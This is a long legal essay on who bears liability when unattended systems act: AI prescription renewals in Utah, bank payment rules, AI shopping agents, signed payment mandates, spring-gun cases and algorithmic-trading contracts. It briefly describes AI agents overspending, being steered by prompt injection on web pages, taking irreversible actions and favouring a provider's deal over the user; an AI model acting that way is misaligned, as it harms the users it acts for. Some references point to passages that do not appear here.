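Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. Patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have, and Doctronic must protect the two state agencies from claims arising from its work. Either the state or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time.

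Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a paper from Stanford University. An injured patient can still sue. The state also requires companies in its pilots to insure themselves against harm caused by AI, or to set aside their own money for it, and bars them from broadly disclaiming liability in their terms of use.

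Each renewal also lists a licensed doctor as the prescriber. This is reasonable while a doctor approves every case. Later, the doctor's approval may come only through what the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls "the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". That protocol is, in effect, a standing order that delegates to a machine.

Under the federal hospital rule, which does not govern Doctronic, a doctor has to sign for each patient treated under a standing order and can reject the treatment. Doctronic's last phase would lack this check, because a doctor would be the named prescriber for many patients whose cases he or she had never opened. It would be fair to hold that doctor responsible for a careless protocol or for ignoring warning signs in the sample, but much less fair to blame the doctor for a single bad renewal that nobody had shown them. The company should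 answer for that renewal.

It is uncertain whether a court would agree. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who sits on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that it was unclear whether the company would bear the responsibility that a signing doctor normally has. She said courts had not settled the question, mostly because nobody had brought it before them.

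## Standing payment instructions, from bank orders to AI agents

Courts have not settled who is liable when an AI system wrongly renews a prescription. They have much more experience with payments made on old instructions, because banks make such payments every day and customers soon notice missing money.

British banks use "standing order" in a narrow sense. The customer fixes the amount and date, and the bank keeps sending the money until the customer cancels. With a direct debit, the customer lets a payee collect money from the account, and the payee fixes the amount and date. A tenant might pay £900 in rent by standing order and use a direct debit for the electricity bill, which depends on the meter reading.

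A direct debit therefore gives discretion to a company that benefits from taking more money, whereas a nurse following a hospital's standing order gains nothing from giving an extra dose. Payment rules deal with the company's conflict of interest by making it announce changes in advance and by letting the customer stop payments or get money back.

### Keeping control of recurring payments

The main British rules are the Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the Direct Debit Guarantee, which covers every direct debit. In the United States, Regulation E sets the rules on recurring consumer payments in eCFR's *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers*.

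| | British direct debits | American recurring debits |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The customer agrees in a form arranged with the bank | The customer signs, on paper or electronically, and gets a copy |
| Changed amounts | The payee gives notice, normally ten working days ahead | The payee or bank gives written notice ten days ahead |
| Stopping a payment | By the end of the previous business day | At least three business days ahead |
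| Refunds | The bank refunds errors in full and at once | The bank refunds unauthorised payments, apart from a capped amount |
| Burden of proof | The bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly | The bank must prove that the customer authorised the payment |

British customers can also recover some payments they did authorise. If the authorisation gave no exact amount and the payee took more than the customer could reasonably have expected, the customer has eight weeks to ask the bank for a refund. Someone whose electricity bill is usually about £100 could use this rule to challenge a debit of £900.

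A bank standing order carries no such right, because the customer chose the amount. A tenant who moves out and forgets to cancel the order will keep paying the old landlord and have to ask the landlord for the money back.

Regulation E relies more on warnings. A customer can choose to be notified only when a payment falls outside an agreed range. The official commentary, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers*, requires a range that the customer could anticipate. For a gas bill, it might run from the lowest summer bill to the highest winter one.

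Suppose that range is $30 to $210. A January bill of $180 needs no notice, but one of $260 does. Because the customer must stop a payment at least three business days before it is due, ten days' notice leaves about a week to act. A payment outside the range still goes through unless the customer stops it, so the range is not a spending limit.

Once a customer tells the bank that an authorisation has ended, the bank must block that payee's future debits, without waiting for the payee to stop sending them. The customer can give this notice by phone, but the bank may ask for written confirmation. If none arrives within 14 days, the bank can start paying the debits again, even if the customer thought the call was enough.

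These American rules on notice and stopping cover only payments that a customer has authorised in advance to recur at roughly regular intervals. An AI agent told to buy shoes when the price drops will make one payment at an unpredictable time, so the customer gets no ten-day warning, even though nobody is watching when the agent pays.

### When a security check replaces consent

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every American state has adopted in nearly identical form, covers business payment orders and all wire transfers. It lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure for checking that orders are genuine. Under New York's version, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (New York State Senate, 2025), an order that passes the procedure binds the customer "whether or not authorized".

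Suppose a company and its bank agree that every payment order needs a password and a code from an electronic device. A thief gets both and sends $400,000 abroad. The company bears the loss if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank can prove that it acted in good faith and followed the procedure.

To decide whether a procedure was reasonable, a court considers the customer's wishes, the size and frequency of the customer's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and the procedures similar banks use. A customer who refuses a reasonable procedure and agrees in a record to be bound by a weaker one has little basis for complaint later.

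The company can still shift the loss to the bank by proving that the order came neither from someone it had trusted with payments nor from someone who got into its systems or took the codes from a source it controlled. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203* applies this test regardless of "whether the customer was at fault", so a company can lose the money even if it guarded its codes carefully.

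The rule is harsh, but a bank can check a code within seconds and cannot check what a finance director intended. The rule also gives customers a defence, because the bank must prove that it obeyed any instruction restricting which orders it could accept. If the company had told the bank to reject orders above $50,000 to new payees, the bank could not charge it for the thief's $400,000. A limit given only to a clerk or an AI agent would not protect the company.

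New York's wording, in force since 3 June 2026, requires a record of such an instruction. The bank can ignore an instruction that conflicts with a recorded agreement or arrives too late to act on.

The company can cancel an order before the bank accepts it, but the cancellation must also pass the security procedure unless the bank agrees to waive it. A finance director who discovers the theft and telephones the bank without the device may be unable to stop the payment. After the bank accepts the order, the company normally needs the bank's consent, or a payment system rule that allows cancellation, to cancel it.

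An order can also survive its sender's death. Under the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, death or legal incapacity revokes an order only if the bank knows about it and has a reasonable opportunity to act. If a shop owner orders a wire transfer on Friday and dies on Saturday, a bank that does not know of the death can properly pay on Monday. Agency law has the same rule for human delegates.

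But an order that the bank has not accepted lapses five business days after its payment date. Although it can remain in effect after the sender dies, it cannot stay pending and unnoticed for months, unlike the purchasing manager's instruction to cancel suppliers' contracts.

### When a bank must obey and when it must ask

A bank may know that an instruction is genuine and still have reason to think the customer is making a serious mistake. Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare Duty Redefined* (2023) describes how a fraudster persuaded a British couple, Mr and Mrs Philipp, to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. A police officer warned them about the fraud at their home, but Mrs Philipp went to a Barclays branch and authorised the payments anyway. She later sued, arguing that the bank should have protected her.

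In July 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Philipp v Barclays*. Lord Leggatt described a bank's basic duty to pay as its customer instructs and added, "This duty is strict" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Quincecare Duty Recast by the Supreme Court*, 2023). If the account holds enough money and the customer has clearly authorised the payment, the bank must make it promptly.

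Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2023) explain that the bank has to take care over an instruction only when its validity or content is unclear, or when it leaves the bank a choice. If a customer writes "pay Smith £5,000" and has two payees called Smith, the bank should ask which one.

A bank must also ask questions when someone who acts for the customer seems to be stealing from them. This is the Quincecare duty, named after an earlier case that Buddle Findlay describes. Suppose a finance manager with authority to pay suppliers tells the bank to send £2 million to their own personal account. The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, so it should contact someone else at the company before paying.

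According to Maitland Chambers' *The Supreme Court hand down a landmark judgment*, the court treated this duty as an ordinary application of agency law. The finance manager had no authority to steal, so the order to pay £2 million was not really the company's. Mrs Philipp's instruction was her own, although a lie led her to give it.

It is easy to sympathise with her, especially since banks see far more fraud than their customers do. But if banks were liable whenever they should have doubted a customer's judgement, they would hold up many payments that customers wanted and had good reason to make. According to Travers Smith's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, the court did let her pursue a separate claim that Barclays had been slow to try to recover the money.

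Regulators later found a better way to share such losses. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money within the UK, up to a limit initially set at £85,000. A victim doesn't have to prove that a bank clerk should have refused to pay. The scheme would not have helped the Philipps, whose money went abroad.

Neither part of the Philipp ruling clearly covers an AI agent. If the agent pays through the customer's own login, the bank may take this for a direct instruction from the customer and consider itself bound to obey. If the bank knows that software sent the instruction, the customer looks more like the company with the finance manager. But an AI agent fooled by a fake invoice is not trying to defraud anyone. Because the Quincecare duty rests on lack of authority, a court could extend it to a bank that ignored clear signs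 that an AI agent was exceeding its limits, though it is uncertain whether one would.

The reimbursement scheme has a similar gap, since its designers planned for cases in which a fraudster deceives a person. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary published on 2 December 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, asks who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an AI agent into paying, and argues that regulation has not yet caught up.

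### Why customers usually pay when an AI agent overspends

Suppose an American customer gives an AI agent debit card details and tells it to buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each. The agent buys two at $900 each.

As far as the bank is concerned, the customer generally owes the full $1,800. Under Regulation E, a customer who hands over payment credentials is presumed to have authorised the payments that follow, even if the agent goes beyond what the customer intended, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the American law firm Goodwin. This changes if the customer had already told the bank, and not only the agent, that the agent's authority was over, or if the bank broke its own security procedures.

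The customer would have been better off if a thief had copied the card details and bought the same tickets. According to *The Next AI Frontier*, a briefing by another American law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, the law usually limits a customer's loss from unauthorised debit payments to at most $500 if the customer gives the bank adequate notice. For credit cards the limit is typically $50, and card networks' "zero liability" promises often remove even that liability. But these protections cover only unauthorised payments, and the customer has usually given them up by handing over the card details.

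A sensible reason for treating the two cases differently is that the customer chose the AI agent, and the bank had no part in what the customer told it. If private instructions could undo a payment, people could lend a card to a friend to buy concert tickets, go to the concert, and then claim that the friend had spent too much. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes the same problem for AI agents, where a bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

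The argument is weaker for an AI agent than for a friend. Most people can judge whether a friend is reliable, but they can't inspect an agent's software, and the company that built it is in a much better position to prevent overspending. The bank could also be told the limit. Under Article 4A, a business can give its bank a spending limit that the bank must respect. If consumers could do the same for AI agents, there would be little reason to hold them responsible for payments over the limit.

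Customers have somewhat more scope to dispute a credit card payment. Under Regulation Z, the federal rule for credit cards, a payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this standard arguably covers an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, so the customer may lose the argument about the tickets here too.

However, a credit card customer can also dispute a purchase because they did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed. If the concert tickets never arrive, the customer can get the money back through the card company, and in practice the seller bears the loss.

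That right creates a problem for sellers, because a customer who simply dislikes what an AI agent chose has a reason to present the complaint as a problem with delivery. A seller with too many disputed payments may face penalties or lose the ability to accept cards. Large sellers can use contracts to pass this risk to the company that runs the AI agent, but smaller ones often lack the bargaining power. Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers who cannot prove that a customer authorised a purchase to use their existing fraud controls to block AI agents.

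In November 2026, Citi, PNC and Citizens told American customers that they were responsible for what an outside AI agent did in their accounts, according to *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), an article by the British software company Digital Royalty. Goodwin notes that banks can also forbid customers to use their payment credentials with AI agents at all.

### The flight that met every instruction

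The law is much less settled on disputes between the customer and the company that provides the AI agent. No American payment statute deals with them, so courts would have to apply general principles of agency and contract. Whether software can make a binding contract with the seller is a separate question.

Goodwin gives an example in which an AI agent books a connecting flight that meets everything the user specified, but leaves the passenger only an hour to clear customs and check their bags in again. Suppose the user had asked for a fare below $700, one stop and arrival before 6 p.m. A $640 ticket with this connection could meet all three requirements.

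The bank would treat the payment as authorised. A credit card dispute would probably fail too, because the airline delivered the ticket the AI agent ordered. The user's remaining option would be a claim against the company behind the agent. The user could argue that anyone who asks for a flight obviously wants one they can catch, so the instruction included that condition even though it was unwritten.

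The company would reply that its agent met every condition the user chose. It might add that the user could have set a minimum connection time, and that some passengers with hand luggage would accept a one-hour connection. No list of preferences can cover everything, and the company cannot know which omissions a user will later regret.

The user has the better argument. A delegate's authority depends on what it reasonably understands the principal to want, and a human travel agent would at least have mentioned the connection. The company also has data on thousands of journeys, so it can foresee tight connections more easily than someone who flies twice a year. The company's case would be stronger if the agent had displayed the connection time and the user had approved it. Goodwin does not predict who would win and says it depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records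 exist.

A company could avoid most such disputes by asking the user to approve every purchase, but then the user might as well book the flight themselves. Goodwin suggests asking for approval only when a purchase is risky, such as when the seller or amount is unusual. That would have caught the $1,800 concert tickets, but a $640 fare from a well-known airline looks normal. To catch the bad flight, the agent would have to check whether the passenger could use the ticket and, if there was serious doubt, ask the user.

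In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) writes that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." The user gave the AI agent permission to spend $700, but it is much less clear that the user also let the agent decide how much risk of missing a flight was acceptable.

### Signed mandates for purchases made with nobody present

Technology companies have tried to solve part of this problem by recording permission in a form that others can check. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later passed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards. The current version, set out in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an AI agent may buy and how it may pay.

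If a user wants an agent to buy some shoes when their price drops below $100, the process works as follows:

1. The agent tells the user what it understands the task to be. The user confirms it, for example with a fingerprint, on a screen that no language model controls.
2. This creates two signed "open" mandates. One lists the acceptable shoes and sellers, and the other sets the payment limits. Both contain the agent's public key, a code that stops other software from using them.
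3. The user leaves. When the price falls, the seller signs a record of the basket, and the agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the amount and payee against the limits before releasing a payment token. The seller checks that the shoes match the user's list.
5. The seller and its payment processor issue signed receipts, which people can use as evidence in a dispute.

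A mandate can limit the price, the payees, the dates and the total budget. It can also permit repeat purchases, such as one a month for a year.

These limits hold even if the AI agent judges badly. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. It therefore treats every AI agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary, predictable code to check the limits, whereas the Patriot crew in 2003 had no comparable check on their computer. If a malicious web page leads the agent to choose a worse pair from the user's list, the user still cannot lose more than $100.

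The checks work much better for numbers than for preferences. Another example in the documentation is an instruction to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The budget fits easily into a mandate, but the standard limits can't express "close to the main stage" except by listing every acceptable ticket. Developers can create new kinds of limit, but they must specify how to check each one.

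A mandate would not have prevented the unusable flight either, unless it had included the connection time. The price and payee were both within the limits, so the signed records would mainly help the airline and the AI company show that the agent had done what the user approved. Those records cover only what the user agreed to, and the dispute is about the connection time, which the user never mentioned.

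The signature may also provide less assurance than it seems to. In one version of the system, the AI agent's provider signs the mandate with its own key after the user confirms the purchase. If the user and the provider later disagree about what the user approved, the main evidence comes from the provider. A signature made with a key that only the user controls would be stronger evidence. The difference could matter legally for recurring debits from American bank accounts, because under the official commentary on Regulation E, only the consumer may authorise them.

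AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent has had enough time to finish the task, and a sample mandate in the documentation lasts one hour. This default works well for a purchase the agent can make immediately, but less well for the shoes, because nobody knows when the price will fall. A user who sets a six-month limit may buy other shoes in the meantime, and the mandate would still permit the purchase.

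The protocol also has a form of escalation. A seller unsure whether it can meet the user's request can require the user to come back and confirm. This would help with an ambiguous order, but a seller that wants the sale has a reason not to ask. The current version does not yet cover one shopping agent delegating a mandate to another.

AP2 also leaves the card networks to set the rules on who pays when something goes wrong, but it supplies evidence that would make some cases easy. If a mandate limited the concert tickets to $800 in total and a $1,800 payment still went through, some company failed to carry out a required check. That company should bear the loss, because it could no longer use the usual excuse that nobody could see the customer's instructions.

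### What card networks and regulators decided in 2026

Visa now requires companies that let AI agents place orders to register with its network, according to Goodwin. They must verify the user's instruction, apply controls that match what the user permitted, and keep detailed records of each transaction. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance on such payments, and its Agent Tokens link a particular AI agent to a customer's account and to the permissions the customer gave.

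Following the network's rules should protect a company from the network's fines, but a customer can still sue on the grounds that the agent exceeded its authority or broke the contract. A company could therefore follow all of Visa's rules and still have to refund the user for the unusable flight.

In March 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, said it would consider whether payments by AI agents required new regulation, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026). The FCA is also working with the Treasury on a wider revision of the payment rules, according to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*.

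Demand for AI agents may be substantial. Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that research for the FCA suggested about a fifth of British adults might be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals set in advance. The figure reflects what people expect to do, so it may overstate how many will trust an AI agent with their bank account.

In October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering the identity of AI agents, delegated authority, accountability and how agents carry out transactions, as described in PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). On 24 November it published its expectations for firms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

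*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) summarises the guidance. Banks and other regulated firms remain responsible for the AI systems they use, including those they buy from other companies. They should also prepare to deal with customers' AI agents by working out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. A company cannot avoid regulation merely by calling itself a technology provider, because an agent that moves money may need the FCA's authorisation.

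The FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payment instructions from AI agents, and what liabilities they might take on by doing so. This lets each bank choose a policy while the framework is still being written, but it serves customers poorly. Two people could give the same AI agent the same instructions and lose the same amount, yet their banks could treat them differently.

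## Devices left to act alone: spring guns and automated contracts

Some devices act after their owner has set them and gone home, when nobody is there to notice a mistake. By contrast, a bank clerk who sees an odd payment can telephone the customer, and even the Patriot crew had a minute to hold fire. Courts dealt with unattended devices long before AI, and one of the best-known American rulings, the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971), concerns a shotgun in an empty farmhouse.

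### The shotgun in the bedroom

Bertha Briney inherited the house in 1957, and nobody lived there afterwards. For ten years people broke in, smashed windows and took household goods. She and her husband Edward boarded the doors and windows and put up "no trespass" signs, but the break-ins continued. On 11 June 1967 they tied a shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom doorknob, so that opening the door would fire it. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. They posted no warning about the gun.

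Five weeks later Marvin Katko, a petrol station attendant, broke in with a friend to look for old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the shot blew away much of his lower right leg. He spent 40 days in hospital, and the leg healed shorter. Katko pleaded guilty to stealing property worth less than $20, and a court fined him $50. He sued the Brineys, and a jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. His medical bills and lost wages came to about $3,600, so most of the compensation was for pain and lasting disability.

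The Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the award. Owners may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force likely to kill or seriously injure unless the intruder also threatens a person. The same limit applies when they leave a machine to use the force. Edward Briney could not lawfully have shot Katko over some fruit jars if he had been in the bedroom, so he could not set a gun to do it while he was miles away. The court quoted an older US Supreme Court opinion that such an injury is "no more justified than if he had held the gun and fired it". A warning sign would not have given the Brineys a right to shoot either.

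Justice Larson dissented, arguing that the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to shoot anyone, since they said they only wanted to frighten intruders. Their claim is hard to believe, because they loaded the gun and discussed which part of the body it should hit. The majority did not decide whether punitive damages were allowable at all, because the Brineys' lawyers had not raised the point at trial.

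Iowa has since made it a crime to set a spring gun that can seriously injure someone, under the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017). The owner commits the offence by setting the gun, even if nobody opens the door. That timing makes sense because setting the gun is the last step that a person decides.

### Devices that can tell people apart

The Brineys' gun would have shot a child or a firefighter as readily as a thief. A device better at distinguishing between them would avoid some of those injuries, but it is less clear that its owner could lawfully use it. The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Ceballos* (1974) helps to separate the device's accuracy from the lawfulness of using it.

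Don Ceballos, who lived above his garage, wired a pistol to its doors after thieves took some tools and somebody tried to force the lock. While he was out, a 16-year-old boy broke the lock, and the pistol shot him in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon. On appeal he used the as-if-present rule as a defence, arguing that he could lawfully have shot a burglar in person and so could use a device to do it. Courts in several other states had accepted that an owner is not liable if the intruder turns out to be someone the owner could lawfully have shot.

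The Supreme Court of California rejected this defence in criminal cases because it would make guilt depend on who happened to open the door. It also held that Ceballos would have failed anyway, since the boys threatened nobody's life. The court wrote that deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion", whereas an owner who is present may realise he need not shoot. The owner therefore can't rely on a mistake he might reasonably have made if he had been there.

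Security robots have some of the discretion that a spring gun lacks. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) describes a promotional video in which a hooded man peering through windows runs away when two robots roll up to him. The as-if-present rule allows this, because an owner could walk up to the man too. But even armed robots that never mistook a firefighter for a thief could not lawfully shoot Katko, because the Brineys had no right to shoot him and better recognition would not give them one.

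It matters more when the owner does have a right to use force. If an armed intruder threatened a sleeping family, a device that correctly identified the danger might satisfy the as-if-present rule in a civil case. But if the device mistook a drunken neighbour for an attacker, the owner could be liable for an error that a court might excuse if a frightened parent had made it in person. This is fair because the owner, like the planners at Gibraltar, had time to allow for mistakes.

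### Contracts that no person reviewed

Lawmakers worried that a contract made between two computers could be void, because a contract requires two parties to agree and no person had agreed to the deal. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, removes that doubt. Almost every American state has adopted it.

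The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to one without a person's review. Section 14, which appears in the Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, provides that two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program can also form a contract with a person if the person takes a step they are free to refuse and have reason to know will complete the deal. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

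The drafters' comments describe a carmaker whose computer orders parts when its data fall within preset limits. The supplier's computer checks the order against its own limits, confirms it and arranges shipment. Both companies are bound, though no employee at either has seen the order.

According to the comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that AI might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly, but they did not work out what should change. Under Section 14, a company cannot escape a contract merely because nobody reviewed it. The section leaves the law of mistake unchanged, however, so the company may still have a defence if the price was absurd.

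### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal rejected that defence in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those offers, so the program lost access to outside prices.

Without Quoine's offers, the exchange had few normal prices left. On 19 April its software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which came from the trading firm B2C2. B2C2's program needed a price to work from even when the market was empty, so Maxime Boonen, a director of the firm, had given it a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether, far above the market price of about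 0.04 bitcoin.

B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine discovered this the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, relying on Quoine's terms, which described a filled order as "irreversible".

Quoine argued that the customers had made a mistake that B2C2 could not fairly exploit. A court may set aside a contract if one party was fundamentally mistaken about its terms and the other knew. But no person at B2C2 had chosen these trades, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted and at what time.

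The majority, four judges according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), looked to the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that such a program generally does only what its programmer set it to do. The programmer's state of mind was therefore the nearest thing to a decision about the price.

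Under the test set out in WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, Quoine had to show that Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and that he acted to take advantage of this. The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the software, but the appeal court also considered anything he learned up to the moment of each contract.

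B2C2 won its contract claim because Boonen had not known of any mistake and the customers' error concerned how the exchange worked rather than a term of the contract. Asia Law Network adds that Quoine's programmers were responsible for blocking trades at such prices.

The longer period improves on the trial judge's approach. If Boonen had learned on 18 April that Quoine's prices had failed and had left his program running to profit from it, the court could have held that against B2C2. The clerk in the packaging company is in a similar position after learning that the only other supplier has gone bankrupt. But the test applied to Boonen also favours firms that do not watch their software, because someone who never checks is less likely to learn anything that could be held against the firm.

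Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, dissented. He would have considered what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. This test resembles the as-if-present rule. A human trader who knowingly accepted 250 times the market price from a confused customer would risk losing the profit, and it is odd that B2C2 could keep its profit because its staff were not watching. Mance's approach is better for software that runs unattended, although the majority's approach gives traders more certainty that their deals will stand, and Quoine's carelessness caused the problem.

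His answer would also be easier to apply to AI agents, because a court can ask what a reasonable trader would have thought of a price even if no programmer chose it. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines systems that, unlike B2C2's, may respond differently to the same input. When a language model proposes a price, its developer has never heard of the deal, and the user may have typed only "sell when the market looks good".

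### When the other side may not rely on the act

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024 by the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL, 2025), is closer to Mance's approach. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, an automated system's act is attributed by whatever procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, the act is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The official guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

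Article 8, which countries may leave out, limits the consequences. The other party cannot rely on the act if two conditions are met:

- The party that used the system could not reasonably have expected the act.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Quoine's customers would have had a good case under this rule. They could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, and a reasonable trading firm would have known that. But article 8 applies only where the parties have not agreed otherwise, and B2C2 could reply that they had, because Quoine's terms made filled orders irreversible.

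The rule would be less help to the company whose AI agent cancelled a packaging contract at 3 a.m. Suppose the supplier welcomes the cancellation because it can now charge other customers more. The supplier knows the notice must have resulted from an error. But a clerk's wrong entry is an ordinary mistake, so a court could well find that the company should have expected something like this. If the supplier instead sues for wrongful cancellation, article 10 prevents the company from excusing itself merely because it used an automated system.

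UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to determine what a party "knows" when its system acts alone. One suggestion was to look at how the party designed the system and the circumstances in which it put it into operation. The commission left the matter to judges, so a country could enact the whole model law and still face the question that divided the court in *Quoine*. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting terms that companies could put in their own contracts without waiting for legislation, although the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

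### Why an AI system is not an agent in law

The American phrase "electronic agent" is misleading, because agency in law is a relationship between persons. As Riedl and Desai explain, the principal and the agent must both consent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An AI system can produce the words "I agree", but it has no legal capacity to consent. UNCITRAL likewise treats automated systems as tools with "no independent will or legal personality", and it avoided the word "decision" when describing what they do.

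No court can order an AI system to pay for harm it causes, so any loss has to fall on the user, the companies that built or supplied the system, or the person it harmed. When an employee is careless, by contrast, the victim can sue the employee as well as the employer.

Loyalty is a further difficulty. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys the more expensive one because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach a duty to put the principal's interests first. The AI system owes no such duty, so the user needs a claim against the provider, and may never discover that the cheaper offer existed.

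A legislature could make AI systems legal persons, as it has done with companies. This would not help victims much unless each system also had money or insurance. Otherwise a user could send out an AI agent with no assets and leave its creditors with nobody worth suing.

Courts already reject attempts to blame the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal dismissed the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US court allowed a claim to proceed that a company supplying AI screening tools had acted as an employer's agent. This is consistent with the general rule because the alleged agent was Workday, a company that can pay damages, not its software.

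### Liability rules in December 2026

California has enacted a similar rule. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new liability, so the victim must still establish a claim such as negligence. The defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

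The argument about foresight may not help defendants much. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. In published incidents, AI agents have already exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions. A company that deploys one can therefore expect some harm of that kind, even if it could not have predicted which contract the agent would cancel.

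The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof that they were careless. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale, so a system's later behaviour can affect the manufacturer's liability.

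The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. Someone hurt by a defective household robot could use it, but the packaging supplier and the customer whose AI agent bought two $900 concert tickets would have to rely on contract law, negligence or payment rules.

Another case may clarify what developers owe the public. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The complaint follows several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models. The allegations remain unproven, and because the case concerns the developer's precautions, it may not settle what an ordinary user owes when an agent goes wrong.

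Some lawyers would go further and make whoever deploys an AI agent strictly liable for the harm it does. Blycha and colleagues warn that this could discourage people from using AI agents unless they can manage and insure the risk. They propose registering every agent to an identifiable legal person, with machine-readable limits on its authority. Their concern about insurance is reasonable, but without strict liability an injured stranger may have to prove carelessness using records that only the deployer or provider holds. The stranger also had no say in the decision to leave the agent running unattended.

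## AI agents working under standing orders

The Brineys' shotgun could do only one thing, which they fixed in advance with a length of wire. People who leave an AI agent running usually instruct it in ordinary English, and the agent has to interpret their words while they are away. OpenClaw is software for running such an agent on one's own computer. *Standing orders*, the page in its manual on writing these instructions, describes them as "permanent operating authority for defined programs". A program in this sense is a recurring job, such as sorting the morning's email.

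### One order, line by line

An OpenClaw order has four parts: a scope (what the agent may do), triggers, approval gates and escalation rules. The manual's main example is an order for a weekly status report.

| Line | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (the scope) | Compile data, write the report and deliver it to "stakeholders" | Who the stakeholders are |
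| Trigger | Every Friday at 4 p.m. | Whether to send it on a public holiday |
| Approval gate | None for standard reports, but flag anomalies for a person to review | Whether a flagged report goes out before the review |
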